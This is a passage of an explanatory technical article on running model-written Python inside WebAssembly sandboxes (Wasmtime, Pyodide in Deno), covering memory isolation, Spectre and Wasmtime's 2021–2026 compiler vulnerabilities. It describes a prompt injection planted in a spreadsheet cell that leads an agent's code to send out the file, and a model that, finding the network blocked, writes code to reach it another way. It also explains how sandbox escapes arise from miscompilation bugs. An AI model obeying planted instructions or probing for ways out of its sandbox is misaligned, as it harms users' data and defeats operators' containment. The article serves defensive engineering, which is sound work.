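# Running model-written code in WebAssembly: server-side runtimes and Pyodide

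## What does it mean to run model-written code in WebAssembly?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, and one common tool runs code. The model writes a short program, usually in Python, and the application around the model often runs it before anyone has read it. WebAssembly (Wasm), a portable low-level instruction format, is one way to contain that program. Software called a runtime checks a WebAssembly program, then compiles or interprets it inside a sandbox, where the program can reach only what the surrounding software supplies.

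Two arrangements are common. In one, a server application embeds Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime written in Rust. In the other, the application starts a JavaScript engine and uses it to run Pyodide, which is CPython (the standard Python interpreter) compiled to WebAssembly. Both use the same instruction format, but the software between the Python program and the machine differs considerably.

### One request, and what can go wrong with it

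Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales and asks an agent for each month's total. The application sends the request to the model, along with some context such as the column names. The model returns a dozen lines of Python that read the file, group the rows by month and add up the sales. The application runs those lines, collects what they print, and shows the user the totals.

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* divides nearly the same sequence into five steps, with a bar chart in place of the totals, and identifies the fourth as the dangerous one. In that step, the simplest kind of application runs the model's text on the server itself by passing it to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. The code then has all the access the application has, which may include other customers' spreadsheets, the database password and the network.

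The program may do harm because the model made a mistake, such as writing a loop that never ends or saving a monthly summary over the original file. A fairly simple barrier will usually stop the damage from spreading.

In prompt injection, by contrast, someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. One cell of the spreadsheet might contain an instruction to send the whole file to an outside address, and the Python that the model writes might do so. The attacker can study the sandbox beforehand and try many times.

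A model may also exceed its authorisation with no attacker involved. Suppose the totals need exchange rates and the application has blocked the network. The model could report the problem, or write code that looks for another way to reach the network. A barrier that is good enough for accidents may not stop code that searches for its weak points.

A sandbox does not check whether a program's answer is right. A program that counts March twice will run to the end and return the wrong total. A sandbox also does not protect against misuse of access that the application granted on purpose. If the program may read the spreadsheet and use the network, planted instructions can get the file sent out without breaking any rule.

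A sandbox limits what any code inside it can reach, without checking whether the code is suspicious. Another approach is to inspect the Python before it runs and refuse anything suspicious, but NVIDIA considers such filters rarely sufficient. A filter that bans one module because it interacts with the operating system can miss another module that does the same job, or a library that uses the banned module indirectly.

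### Guest and host

The guest is the program inside the sandbox. The host is the program that embeds the runtime and controls what the guest may use. In the spreadsheet case, the host is the agent's application or a helper process that the application starts.

The World Wide Web Consortium's *WebAssembly Specification* (2019) gives guests "no ambient access to the computing environment". A guest can calculate, and it can read and write its linear memory, a single block of bytes that the runtime confines it to. To do anything else, such as open a file or read the clock, it must call a host function, which is a function outside the sandbox that the host lets it call. Host functions are also called imports, because a WebAssembly module lists the ones it needs and the host supplies them when it starts the module.

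WebAssembly itself prescribes none of these functions. According to WebAssembly's *Portability* page, the format has an import mechanism but no system calls of its own, and the host environment defines which imports are available. The strength of a sandbox therefore depends on the host as well as the format. Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* (2019) acknowledges that a host can put every capability into the sandbox, which leaves the host no better off than if it had no sandbox.

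### Why Python needs an interpreter inside the sandbox

A compiler can translate a program in Rust or C directly into a module of WebAssembly instructions. Where the Rust source opens a file, the module calls a host function that opens files.

Python does not translate as directly. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, the open-source developer Simon Willison (2026) explains that languages such as Python and JavaScript have features like `eval`, which can produce new code while the program is running, so a full interpreter has to be present to execute it. A developer therefore compiles the interpreter, which is mostly written in C, to WebAssembly once, long before any user asks for monthly totals. The model's Python enters the sandbox later as text, and the interpreter reads it there.

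The runtime therefore executes the interpreter's instructions rather than the Python code, and it confines them in the same way whether the Python adds up a column or tries to delete one. The interpreter also adds computation of its own. In *Run Python code in a WebAssembly sandbox*, Willison measured this in fuel, which Wasmtime uses to limit how many operations a guest can execute before the runtime stops it. With CPython as the guest, a one-line program that printed "hello world" used about 231 million units, and a program that loaded the database library SQLite and ran a query used about 382 million. Most of the first figure must come from starting the interpreter, because printing two words takes almost no work.

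Security improves too, because bugs in the interpreter's C code are now inside the sandbox. Willison wrote his 2026 version with the help of coding agents, and it includes 78 lines of C that he says he is not qualified to write himself. He accepts the risk because he believes a fatal flaw in that C would, at worst, make execution fail with an exception. This is slightly too optimistic, because according to the W3C specification, a program in an unsafe language can still corrupt its own data inside linear memory, so a flaw could produce a wrong total without an exception. But his main point, that the flaw should not affect the host, is sound as long as the runtime and the host functions are correct.

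### Where the two stacks came from

WebAssembly began in browsers. Luke Wagner made the first commits to its design repository in April 2015, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Ten Years of WebAssembly*. Titzer's *WebAssembly* dates its arrival on the web to 2017, as the fourth official language after HTML, CSS and JavaScript. The W3C made it a standard in December 2019, and Rossberg announced the third version in *Wasm 3.0* in September 2025.

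Emscripten, the first tool that produced WebAssembly, compiles C and C++. C programs rely on a standard library to open files and print text. Browsers have no such library, so Emscripten's developers wrote one in two parts. One part goes into the WebAssembly module, and the other is JavaScript that passes requests to the browser. A module built with Emscripten therefore needs JavaScript around it, and so does Pyodide, which is built with Emscripten.

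This was awkward on servers. According to Mozilla, developers of early runtimes outside the browser had to imitate Emscripten's JavaScript half function by function, though nobody had designed it as a public interface. In March 2019 Mozilla announced a replacement, the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a standard set of host functions for files, clocks, random numbers and networking that does not depend on JavaScript. The W3C's WASI Subgroup has since published three milestone releases, 0.1 to 0.3.

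### The first stack: an interpreter in Wasmtime

The outermost layer of this stack is the operating system, which runs the application, for instance a web server in Python. The application loads Wasmtime as a library, though its developer, the Bytecode Alliance, also offers it as a command-line program. Wasmtime runs a Python interpreter built for WASI, and the interpreter runs the model's code.

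Wasmtime enforces the limits on memory access and can cap running time and memory size. The application controls everything else through the functions it supplies. WASI grants file permissions for particular files or directories. The host gives the guest a preopened directory, and the guest should be unable to reach files outside it. For the monthly totals, that directory could contain one spreadsheet.

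Willison tried this stack in February 2023. His script loaded a build of CPython 3.11.1 from VMware, passed it the code as a command-line argument and wrote the output to a temporary file. It set a limit of 400 million units of fuel, which a program printing "hello world" ten thousand times used up. It also gave the guest access to the script's own working directory, which the guest saw as the root of its file system. That was harmless in an experiment, but if the directory had held a password file, Wasmtime would have been correct to let the guest read it. Whoever writes the host script is responsible for choosing which directories to share.

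Willison's 2026 version replaces CPython with MicroPython, a small implementation of Python 3 for microcontrollers that includes only part of the standard library. The compiled interpreter is 362 kilobytes. An agent often needs variables from earlier steps, so Willison keeps the interpreter running between steps by having it call a host function that waits until the application has more code. He released the package as an alpha and does not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. He has also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it has not succeeded so far. This is weak evidence of security because it comes from one model and one person's test, and he does not claim otherwise.

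### The second stack: Pyodide in a JavaScript engine

Here the application starts a separate Node.js or Deno process, either of which can run JavaScript outside the browser. Both contain V8, the JavaScript engine from Google's Chrome, which also runs WebAssembly. V8 runs Emscripten's JavaScript along with Pyodide, which executes the model's code.

V8 does the job that Wasmtime does in the first stack and confines Pyodide to its linear memory. But the host is a JavaScript environment, and Pyodide by design lets Python code call into it, so what the Python program can reach depends on what the JavaScript process can. Deno has an advantage over plain Node.js because it denies file, network and process access unless the person who starts it grants permission with flags. Those permissions apply to the whole process, though, and Deno does not distinguish the application's own JavaScript from actions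 started by Python code.

Willison tried this stack in May 2023 and described it in *Running Python code in a Pyodide sandbox via Deno*. A Python application started Deno, sent it code on standard input and read the result from standard output. His first version used the `--allow-read` flag, which lets code in Deno read any file on the machine. He then restricted read access to his own script and the Pyodide folder. He planned to add time and memory limits but had not yet built them.

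| What needs a limit | Interpreter in Wasmtime | Pyodide in Deno |
|---|---|---|
| Access to memory | Wasmtime | V8 |
| Files and network | The WASI functions and directories that the application supplies | Deno's permission flags, for the whole process |
| Other functions the Python can call | Those the application supplies | Those the JavaScript environment contains |
| Running time | Wasmtime, for example through fuel | The application, which can end the process |

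The stacks are not interchangeable. Willison wanted to use Pyodide directly from server-side Python, but the latest advice he found, from October 2024, was that it runs only in a browser or Node.js.

NVIDIA proposes running the code in the user's browser instead of on the server. The application puts the model's Python into a web page, where Pyodide runs it. Malicious code then can't directly attack the server or reach other users' sessions, and the browser's sandbox protects the user's machine. This suits output that the user only needs to look at, such as a chart. If the model needs the results for its next step, the page has to send them back to the application, which should treat them as untrusted data.

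### MCP Run Python

The best-known use of the second stack was MCP Run Python, from Pydantic, the company behind a widely used Python library for validating data. It was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. Willison (2025), in *MCP Run Python*, recognised that the server used his own trick from two years earlier. He ran Pydantic's example, which asks how many days lie between 1 January 2000 and 18 March 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a few lines of code to subtract one date from the other, and the server ran them in Pyodide and returned 9,208.

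The command he used gave Deno network access and permission to read and write one folder of packages. Pydantic later split this into two runs of Deno, one that installed the packages with write permission and another that ran the untrusted code with the folder read-only. Pydantic promised "a secure, sandboxed environment" on the project's documentation page, *MCP Run Python*.

Pydantic withdrew that promise when it archived the project on 30 January 2026. It wrote in the retirement notice in the *MCP Run Python* repository that there is "no safe way to run Python within pyodide safely with reasonable latency". Python code in Pyodide can run arbitrary JavaScript, so it can read any file the process can read and change how later programs run. It can also use up the machine's memory, which Deno has no good way to limit. Pydantic does not blame Pyodide or Deno, since neither was designed as a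 sandbox for untrusted code.

An application could start a new Deno process for every program, so that no program could tamper with the next one's environment, but this would add latency. Pydantic puts Pyodide's start-up time at 2.8 seconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds for Docker, a common container system. Those figures deserve some caution because they come from an article promoting Monty, Pydantic's successor to the project. Monty is a new Python interpreter written in Rust and uses no WebAssembly. Like the first stack, it lets code act on the outside world only through functions the developer supplies.

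MCP Run Python is still available for download, but it is unsafe for running untrusted code. NIST's *CVE-2026-25905 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that the package does not isolate Python from JavaScript and that a fix is unlikely. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2628* (2026) listed every version up to the last, 0.0.22, as affected, with no patch. It advises users to stop using the package immediately and suggests moving to a container, or to a WebAssembly environment with the link to JavaScript disabled.

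A container is one or more processes that share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, but have a restricted view of files, network and other processes. gVisor, a program from Google, sits between a container and that kernel and handles most of the container's system calls itself. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, started for one workload. One example is Firecracker, which NVIDIA mentions as the sturdier but more laborious choice. Any of the three can also go around a WebAssembly stack, so code that escapes the WebAssembly sandbox still faces a second barrier.

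## How does WebAssembly keep a program inside its own memory?

A program compiled directly for a server's processor can use any number as an address, so it can read the application's database password if that is stored in the same process. A WebAssembly program has no instruction for reading the application's memory directly, and the runtime stops the program if it uses an address beyond the end of its own memory. Wasmtime and V8 use much the same method, so what follows applies to both an interpreter in Wasmtime and Pyodide in Deno.

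### Validation

A runtime validates a module before running any of it. Each WebAssembly instruction takes and leaves values of fixed types. For example, an addition of 32-bit integers takes two of them and leaves one. The validator tracks these types through each function and rejects the module if a function adds an integer to a floating-point number, calls a function that does not exist, or jumps into the middle of another function.

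According to Wasmtime's architecture guide, the runtime first checks everything outside the function bodies, such as the declared memories and imports. It then validates and compiles the functions in parallel. Finally, it copies the machine code into a new block of memory and switches that block from writable to executable, so that nothing can alter the code while it runs.

When the guest is a Python interpreter, the runtime validates only the interpreter. It treats the model's program as data, so no Python program can fail validation, however hostile. Validation also cannot determine which addresses the interpreter will use, because the interpreter calculates them as it runs. The runtime has to enforce the bounds of the guest's memory during execution.

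### Addresses and calls

Linear memory starts at address 0 and ends at its current size. When a guest loads from address 16, the machine code adds 16 to the host address where the runtime put the memory. The runtime never exposes that host address to the guest. A compiler that translates C to WebAssembly turns every pointer into an offset of this kind, so any pointer a C program calculates is only a distance from the start of its own memory.

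Function calls need separate protection. An ordinary C program keeps the return address, where execution continues after a function ends, in the same memory as the function's local arrays. Writing past the end of an array can overwrite the return address and send execution somewhere else, and attackers have used this for decades. WebAssembly has an implicit call stack that programs cannot access directly, according to the W3C's *Introduction* to the specification. The runtime stores return addresses outside linear memory, and Wasmtime's *Security* page notes that the guest cannot overwrite them there.

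C programs also call functions through pointers, and CPython does so constantly. WebAssembly functions have no address that the guest can use, so the guest picks a function by its position in the module's function table. Before the call, the machine code checks that the position lies within the table and that the function there has the type the call instruction specifies. Wasmtime gives every function type a number, so the type check compares two integers. If either check fails, the guest traps, meaning the runtime stops it and reports an error to the host. WebAssembly code cannot handle a trap and continue.

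WebAssembly has no instruction for system calls, the requests a normal program makes to the operating system's kernel, so they need no check of this kind.

### One memory access, with numbers

The address in a load instruction combines an index, which the guest calculates while it runs, with a constant offset, which the compiler wrote into the instruction. When a C program reads a field in a record, for example, it calculates where the record starts, and the compiler has already set the offset to the field's distance from that start, such as 600 bytes.

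Suppose the linear memory is one WebAssembly page long, which is 65,536 bytes, and the guest loads a four-byte number from an index plus an offset of 600. If the index is 64,000, the load covers bytes 64,600 to 64,603 and succeeds. If a bug makes the index 65,000, the load would start at byte 65,600, which is 64 bytes past the end of the memory, so WebAssembly requires a trap.

The runtime can check each address by comparing it with the memory's current size. SpiderMonkey's *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025) shows the machine code for this in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The code fetches the memory's size and performs the load only if the address is smaller. Otherwise it reaches an instruction that causes a trap. The real code is longer because it must also handle the offset and sums too large for a register. This check runs at every load and store, which takes time,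 makes the code bigger and occupies the processor's branch predictor. Wasmtime's tuning guide gives a slowdown of between 1.2 and 1.8 times.

### Guard pages instead of comparisons

For 32-bit memories, the runtime can skip the comparison. A 32-bit index can be no larger than 4,294,967,295, so it cannot reach further than 4 GiB from the start of the memory. Most 64-bit machines use 48 bits of an address, which gives each process room for 65,536 ranges of that size. The runtime therefore reserves 4 GiB of addresses for the guest and makes only the first 65,536 bytes readable and writable. The rest uses no physical memory.

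In the example, the load at 65,600 now touches an inaccessible page. The processor raises a fault, and the operating system passes it to Wasmtime as a signal. Wasmtime checks whether the instruction that caused the fault belongs to compiled WebAssembly code and, if so, turns the fault into a trap. A fault from anywhere else points to a bug in the host, which Wasmtime is designed not to hide. The machine code contains no comparison, so a load within bounds takes no extra time.

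The offset can also be a 32-bit number, so the largest index plus the largest offset is 8,589,934,590, almost 8 GiB from the start. The runtime therefore leaves a guard region of unmapped addresses after the 4 GiB. It is 32 MiB by default on 64-bit machines, according to *Struct Config*, the reference for Wasmtime's settings. With an offset of 600, even the largest index lands only 599 bytes into the guard region, and the access faults. With an offset of 100 million, the largest index would land about 66 million bytes beyond the guard region, where the process might keep something else. The offset is part of the instruction, so the compiler adds an explicit comparison to that one access. Offsets this large are very rare, which is why SpiderMonkey uses almost the same guard size.

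Wasmtime also puts a guard region in front of the memory. A correctly compiled guest can never reach it, because an index is never negative. It is there in case the compiler mistakenly treats the index as a signed number, which would turn an index of 3 GiB into minus 1 GiB. Cranelift, Wasmtime's optimising compiler, had an error of this kind in 2021, according to its developer Chris Fallin's talk *Full-Stack Correctness in Wasm* (2025).

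Wasmtime's documentation is inconsistent about the size of the front guard region. The security page and the architecture guide give 2 GiB, while the settings reference gives 32 MiB, the same as for the rear guard. The larger figure is probably the older default, since a security advisory about a 2023 bug, GitHub's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8*, mentions 6 GiB of protection from the start of the memory. The front guard exists to catch accesses through a misread 32-bit index, which can land up to 2 GiB before the memory. A 2 GiB guard would stop all of these accesses, while a 32 MiB guard would stop only those within 32 MiB of the memory. A host can set a larger guard size itself, which uses more address space.

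Address space can run out on a busy server. With 2 GiB guards on both sides, each memory takes 8 GiB, so a 48-bit address space holds at most 32,768 of them, minus whatever the operating system reserves. In a Wasmtime (2023) issue on dynamic memories, the developer Nick Fitzgerald noted that these reservations can limit how many guests a system runs at once. Explicit comparisons need little or no reserved space. Guard pages are clearly the better choice for an agent service that runs only a few hundred interpreters on a machine.

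### Why 64-bit memories need the comparison

By January 2025, Firefox and Chrome had both released support for Memory64, which gives linear memories 64-bit addresses. An index can then be as large as the processor's own addresses, and the runtime cannot reserve the whole address space for one guest, so it has to compare indexes with the memory's size. SpiderMonkey's developers found that programs ran between 10% and more than 100% slower in 64-bit mode, and they see no reason to use it unless a program needs more than 4 GB.

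The comparison is easy to get wrong because the addition before it can overflow. If the index is 8 below the largest number a 64-bit register can hold, adding the offset of 600 wraps the register around to 591. A check on that number would let the access through, although the true sum is far outside the memory, so the machine code must also detect the overflow. Guard pages still save some work. If the guest reads two fields, 8 and 16 bytes after the same index, Wasmtime can check the index once and rely on the guard region to catch either read if it goes past the end of the memory.

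Some 32-bit memories need the comparison too, because the host may have reserved less than 4 GiB or may run on a 32-bit machine. A newer WebAssembly proposal also allows memories whose size is not a multiple of the processor's page size, and guard pages cannot protect these. Many embedded devices have no virtual memory and so cannot have guard pages, as Emma Sudo notes in a 2026 student project at Stanford.

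The standard WebAssembly builds of CPython, including Pyodide, are 32-bit, so on an ordinary server the interpreter that adds up the monthly totals runs with guard pages and very few explicit bounds checks.

### What a guest can still do to itself

None of this protects one part of linear memory from another. If a C library inside the interpreter writes past the end of an array, it overwrites whatever comes next, and the runtime allows the write because it is still within the bounds of linear memory.

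The hidden call stack holds return addresses, but C programs also need local arrays that they can point to. Compilers put those on a second stack inside linear memory, which also holds the heap and the program's constants. Native programs usually keep constants in read-only pages, but linear memory had no such pages. *Everything Old Is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) describes how an overflow could therefore change text that the programmer believed to be fixed.

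An overflow can also redirect calls. The compiler turns a C function pointer into an index into the function table, and the program stores that index in linear memory, where an overflow can change it. The next indirect call that uses the index then goes to a different function. The type check stops this only if the two functions' types differ, and they often match because every C pointer becomes a 32-bit integer in a 32-bit build. A function that takes a pointer to a spreadsheet row can therefore have the same type as one that takes a pointer to a network buffer. Many of CPython's built-in functions share a type that takes two pointers and returns one.

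Suppose the model has written Python that triggers a bug in the library that reads spreadsheets, and whoever planted the instructions now controls the whole interpreter. They could already run any Python they liked inside the sandbox, so the gain is limited, but they can now ignore any restriction that the interpreter itself imposes, such as the developer's removal of a module. They can also call every host function that the interpreter imports, with any arguments, so the host has to enforce any rule that matters.

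The damage also lasts as long as the interpreter does. Willison's MicroPython sandbox keeps its interpreter running between an agent's steps, so a corrupted interpreter would still be in use at the next step. For separate tasks, the Bytecode Alliance (2022) recommends starting a new guest for each one and discarding it afterwards, which Wasmtime does quickly. This limits how far corruption spreads but does not prevent the corruption itself. Wasmtime has since added a setting that checks guests for memory errors as they run, but it is off by default, and Fallin still devoted a separate part of his 2025 talk to the correctness of guest code.

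### Spectre

Processors predict which way a branch will go and start running the instructions there before the branch is decided. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Spectre is a family of attacks that read those traces. The attacker times later operations to work out which data the processor fetched, and from that infers a value that the discarded instructions used.

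An explicit bounds comparison ends in a branch, and the processor may predict the outcome before the comparison finishes. If it wrongly predicts that the index is in bounds, it may fetch data from beyond the linear memory before it corrects the error. This is serious when the same process holds another customer's interpreter or the application's password.

With guard pages, there is no such branch to guess wrongly. Fallin explains in a reply in Wang (2024), *wasmtime security / memory policies help*, that even on a wrongly guessed path, an out-of-bounds 32-bit index lands in the inaccessible region. Where Wasmtime does use explicit comparisons, it adds a conditional move, an instruction that replaces the address with zero if the comparison fails. The processor normally waits for the comparison's result instead of guessing it, so an out-of-bounds address becomes zero, where nothing is mapped,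 before the load can use it.

Wasmtime also protects the table lookup in an indirect call and the instruction that jumps to one of several targets. Without this protection, a wrong branch prediction could send the processor to arbitrary code. Wasmtime's developers were also adding support for a feature of some ARM processors that restricts where indirect jumps may land.

Turning off signal-based traps in Wasmtime removes part of this protection. Some hosts need to do this because they cannot let Wasmtime handle signals, perhaps because other software in the process needs to. Wasmtime then uses explicit comparisons everywhere. But the Spectre protection for memories and tables uses a conditional move that relies on a fault at address zero, so the host must disable that protection too, according to the Wasmtime settings reference. The processor can then speculatively execute past the comparisons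 with no further safeguard, so the host should not put guests that distrust each other in one process.

Wasmtime's default configuration blocks particular known attack routes, but the Bytecode Alliance expects researchers to find more. It also warns against relying on removing the guest's access to clocks, since a program can build a timer from many other things. Running guests in separate operating-system processes is a common defence. This gives up some of WebAssembly's low overhead, but that seems worthwhile for model-written code from different customers. The Deno stack already gets part of this protection because the application's own secrets are in another process.

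### What has to be correct

Five parts have to work for a guest to stay inside its memory.

| Part | What it has to do | What an error could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | Reject every module that breaks the type rules | The compiler translates code that violates its assumptions |
| Compiler | Carry every check and address calculation over into the machine code | The guest reads or writes host memory |
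| Runtime | Reserve and protect memory, handle faults, clear memory before reuse | One guest sees another's data |
| Host functions | Check every address, length and name that the guest passes | The guest borrows the host's own access |
| Processor, with the operating system | Enforce page protection and keep guesses from leaking data | Guard pages or comparisons stop working |

Wasmtime or V8 supplies the first three, depending on the stack.

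Wasmtime is written in Rust, which rules out most memory errors at compile time, and its WebAssembly parser contains none of the code blocks in which Rust suspends those checks. Rust's checks help a good deal with the validator and the runtime. They help much less with the compiler, which can be free of memory errors and still produce the wrong machine code. The bug in the 2023 advisory was a compiler error of this kind that let a guest reach memory about 34 GB from the base of its own memory.

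Rust also does not catch mismatches between two pieces of code that each look correct. ETECS's *CVE-2026-34988* describes such a case in the part of Wasmtime that reuses memory for new guests. The compiler and the runtime used different tests to decide whether they could rely on page protection. As a result, the runtime could fail to reset the protection, and one guest could read data left in memory by the previous one. This could happen only if the host had chosen several unusual settings, including a guard region of zero bytes. Wasmtime versions 36.0.7, 42.0.2 and 43.0.1 contain the fix.

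Application developers write host functions themselves. Suppose the guest asks the host to save 1,000 bytes of results, starting at address 65,000 of its one-page (65,536-byte) memory. The request runs 464 bytes past the end, and the host function must check for this because it has the host's full access. Wasmtime's Rust interface is meant to make such mistakes hard, but it doesn't protect a function that handles raw pointers.

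### Is the sandbox mathematically secure?

Some descriptions of WebAssembly imply that errors of this kind can't happen. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a system for AI agents that trade on financial markets. The theorem prover Lean 4 must prove that each trade obeys the firm's rules before it goes ahead, and the agent's tools run in WebAssembly, which Rashie calls a "mathematically secure sandbox". The source for that description is a post comparing ways to run untrusted code on dev.to, a blogging site for programmers.

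According to WebAssembly's *Type Soundness*, a valid program reads and writes only its own variables, tables and linear memory, and the rules cover every case that can arise. *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* contains a computer-checked proof that the type system is sound, along with a verified interpreter and type checker. The work also exposed several errors in the official specification.

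These results apply to the specification, which describes an abstract machine. Wasmtime instead translates the guest program into instructions for a real processor, and the proof does not cover the translation, the fault handler or the reuse of memory. The abstract machine also has no cache or clock, so the proof cannot rule out Spectre attacks.

Researchers have proved less about implementations. The tool VeriWasm takes a compiled program and proves that its memory accesses and jumps stay inside the sandbox for every possible input. However, it was built for Lucet, an older runtime, and only for memories with guard regions. Fallin explained in a Wasmtime issue that today's Cranelift combines address calculations in ways that are harder to analyse. By 2025 he had a working checker for Wasmtime memories with guard regions, but the version for explicit comparisons was unfinished. For the rest,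 Wasmtime's developers rely mostly on testing. They run huge numbers of random programs and compare the results with those of other implementations, including a formally verified interpreter. This finds many bugs but cannot show that none remain.

Rashie claims that the protected call stack makes control-flow hijacking "mathematically impossible". This is true of return addresses if the implementation is correct, but not of indirect calls, where a corrupted table index can select any function of the matching type. The soundness theorem permits this because it guarantees only that a call reaches a function of the right type, not that it reaches the function the programmer intended.

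Rashie identifies the translation of the firm's rules into Lean as the trading system's main weakness. An attacker who exploits it to get a forbidden trade approved does not need to escape from WebAssembly, because the system itself sends approved trades to the market. WebAssembly therefore would not contain the result, although Rashie expects it to.

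## What happens when the compiler that enforces the boundary is wrong?

When a guest needs explicit bounds checks, Wasmtime's compiler generates both the comparison and the load that follows, and nothing else confirms that the two use the same address. Guard pages depend on the compiler too, because they cover only the addresses that correct machine code can produce. A miscompilation, in which the compiler produces machine code that behaves differently from the original program, can therefore let a valid guest read the host's memory even though the sandbox's design is sound.

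Most miscompilations do less harm than that. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* includes a 2022 advisory about Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, which got some divisions wrong on 64-bit ARM processors because it could treat a large positive constant as negative. An interpreter with this fault might print a wrong monthly average, but its loads and stores would still go through the usual bounds checks, which apply to whatever address the guest has calculated. An error can reach host memory only if it affects the check itself or the steps between the check and the load.

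### One address checked, another loaded

In a toy example, a guest has 100 bytes of linear memory, numbered 0 to 99, on a machine where the guest's numbers run only from 0 to 255. Anything larger wraps around to the start. The guest reads from a list of 8-byte values, so it multiplies the item number by 8 to get the address, which puts item 5 at address 40.

Now the guest tries to access item 40. The product is 320, which wraps around to 64. The machine code compares 64 with 100 and allows the access. The guest reaches the wrong item, but address 64 is inside its memory, so the error affects only the guest.

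Suppose the compiler tries to save an instruction by leaving the multiplication to the load instruction, since many processors can multiply an index by 8 as part of a load. The load calculates with wider numbers, which don't wrap at 255, so it reads from address 320. This is 220 bytes past the end of the guest's memory, although the check passed.

The two calculations agree for every item number up to 31. A normal program whose list fits into 100 bytes never goes above 11, so it would run correctly for years, and most tests would pass. An attacker would choose a number above 31, where the calculations can differ.

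### The failures of 2021 and 2023

CVE-2023-26489, the 2023 bug that let a guest reach memory about 34 GB from the base of its own, was this same error on a larger scale. A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded vulnerability. On x86-64, the usual processor type in servers, Cranelift multiplied an index by 8 after widening it to 64 bits, although the guest's program multiplied it before widening. With guard pages, the compiled code made no bounds comparison, and the resulting address could lie well beyond the protected range. The bug worked under default settings on the most widely used configuration, and RustSec's *Advisories for package 'wasmtime'* rates it critical.

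The signed-index error of 2021, CVE-2021-32629, came to light without an attacker. On 21 April 2021 a service that never crashed began to crash repeatedly, and the faults came from inside compiled WebAssembly code. Fallin traced them to several decisions in Cranelift that were harmless separately:

- On x86-64, a 32-bit instruction also clears the upper half of the 64-bit register it writes to. Cranelift relied on this and left out the separate instruction that would have cleared it.
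- When Cranelift ran short of registers, it saved only the 32 bits in use to the stack.
- When it loaded them back, it filled the upper half as if the number were signed.

A high index could therefore be read back as a negative number. Any large program, including a Python interpreter, might contain code that runs short of registers in this way.

Cranelift's developers compared its results with those of other implementations, checked its use of registers, and varied its internal choices at random. Other people also used it to compile ordinary Rust programs. Even so, Fallin estimated in 2025 that a vulnerability of this sort turned up about once every two years.

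### The search of spring 2026

On 6 April 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) announced that a release three days later would fix at least one critical bug. According to *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026), 11 of the release's 12 advisories came from the team's own three-week search with language-model tools. A user found the other bug in ordinary work. It could crash a host that copied one of Wasmtime's own objects, but no guest could trigger it.

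The 12 advisories were the most Wasmtime had ever published at once, and three times its total for all of 2025. Two were critical, which doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history.

Developers from Mozilla, the University of California San Diego, Akamai and F5 took part. Shun Kashiwa of UC San Diego built a system in which several model agents searched Wasmtime's source code for possible bugs, one compiler and processor type at a time. The system then tried to reproduce each bug with a working demonstration or a test, because a model can describe a convincing bug that isn't there. The team concentrated on the two compilers and on the parts of the runtime where the developers had suspended Rust's memory checks.

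The search found fewer new bugs after the first week and no new security bugs after the second. That is some evidence that the team had found most of what this method could find at the time. It is much weaker evidence that few bugs remain, because agents that use the same models and similar prompts are likely to miss the same bugs.

Six of the 11 bugs were in the compilers. Four were in Winch, the newer compiler, which compiles faster but produces slower machine code, and two were in Cranelift. Both critical bugs were among these six, but neither affected Cranelift on x86-64. The Bytecode Alliance points out that this combination gets the most scrutiny because it has historically been the most used in production.

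### The Cranelift bug on ARM

CVE-2026-34971 closely resembles the invented example. ARM's load instruction can shift an index, which multiplies it by a power of two, and Cranelift has a rule that uses this shift when the amount has a particular value. The rule discarded the wrong bits of the amount before testing it, so it could match amounts it should have rejected. The comparison then used the correct address while the load used a different one, so a guest could read and write anywhere in the host process.

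An attack required every condition listed in the full advisory, which JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* reproduces. The advisory's title mentions only a "sandbox escape on aarch64 Cranelift" (aarch64 is 64-bit ARM), and short summaries often omit the conditions, so the flaw can seem much broader than it was, as if every ARM host were exposed.

| What an attack needed | Wasmtime's default |
|---|---|
| Cranelift on a 64-bit ARM processor | Cranelift is the default compiler |
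| A guest with a 64-bit linear memory | The host allows these by default, but the guest must use one |
| Explicit bounds comparisons | Depends on the memory, and 64-bit memories need them |
| Spectre protection switched off | It is on |

A host on default settings was safe because Spectre protection is on by default, and with it on, Cranelift never generates the faulty load. Some of the confusion probably comes from `wasm_memory64`, the setting that allows 64-bit memories. It is also on by default, so a reader who looks only at that setting will think a default host was vulnerable.

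A developer could expose a host by accident, though, because turning off signal-based traps also removes Spectre protection.

Guests with 32-bit memories, including the standard WebAssembly builds of CPython, were unaffected under any settings. The services most at risk ran on ARM servers, had turned off signal-based traps, and let customers upload their own WebAssembly modules.

OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) gives the bug a severity of 9.0 out of 10. The score mainly reflects how much damage a successful attack could do. It takes into account that an attack needs special conditions, but not how few hosts meet them. Version 32.0.0 introduced the bug, and versions 36.0.7, 42.0.2 and 43.0.1 fix it.

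### The Winch bug

CVE-2026-34987 exposed a host only if its developer had chosen Winch. Like Cranelift in 2021, Winch treated the upper half of a 64-bit register as zero when the register held a 32-bit offset. The upper half was sometimes nonzero, which made the load use the wrong address.

The team's working demonstration on ARM could reach from 32 KiB before the start of the guest's memory to about 4 GiB after it, and neither larger guard regions nor explicit bounds checks prevented this. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987* adds that closely related attacks might reach any address in the host process. Winch made the same assumption on x86-64, but the danger there is theoretical, and a guest may be unable to trigger it.

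Hosts that did use Winch had to upgrade or switch to Cranelift, because no other setting helped. The bug goes back to version 25.0.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026), and the same three releases fix it.

Winch makes most sense for a service that constantly receives new modules and needs to start them quickly. A service that runs model-written Python compiles one interpreter and reuses it for every request, so it gains little from a faster compiler.

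### The other nine bugs

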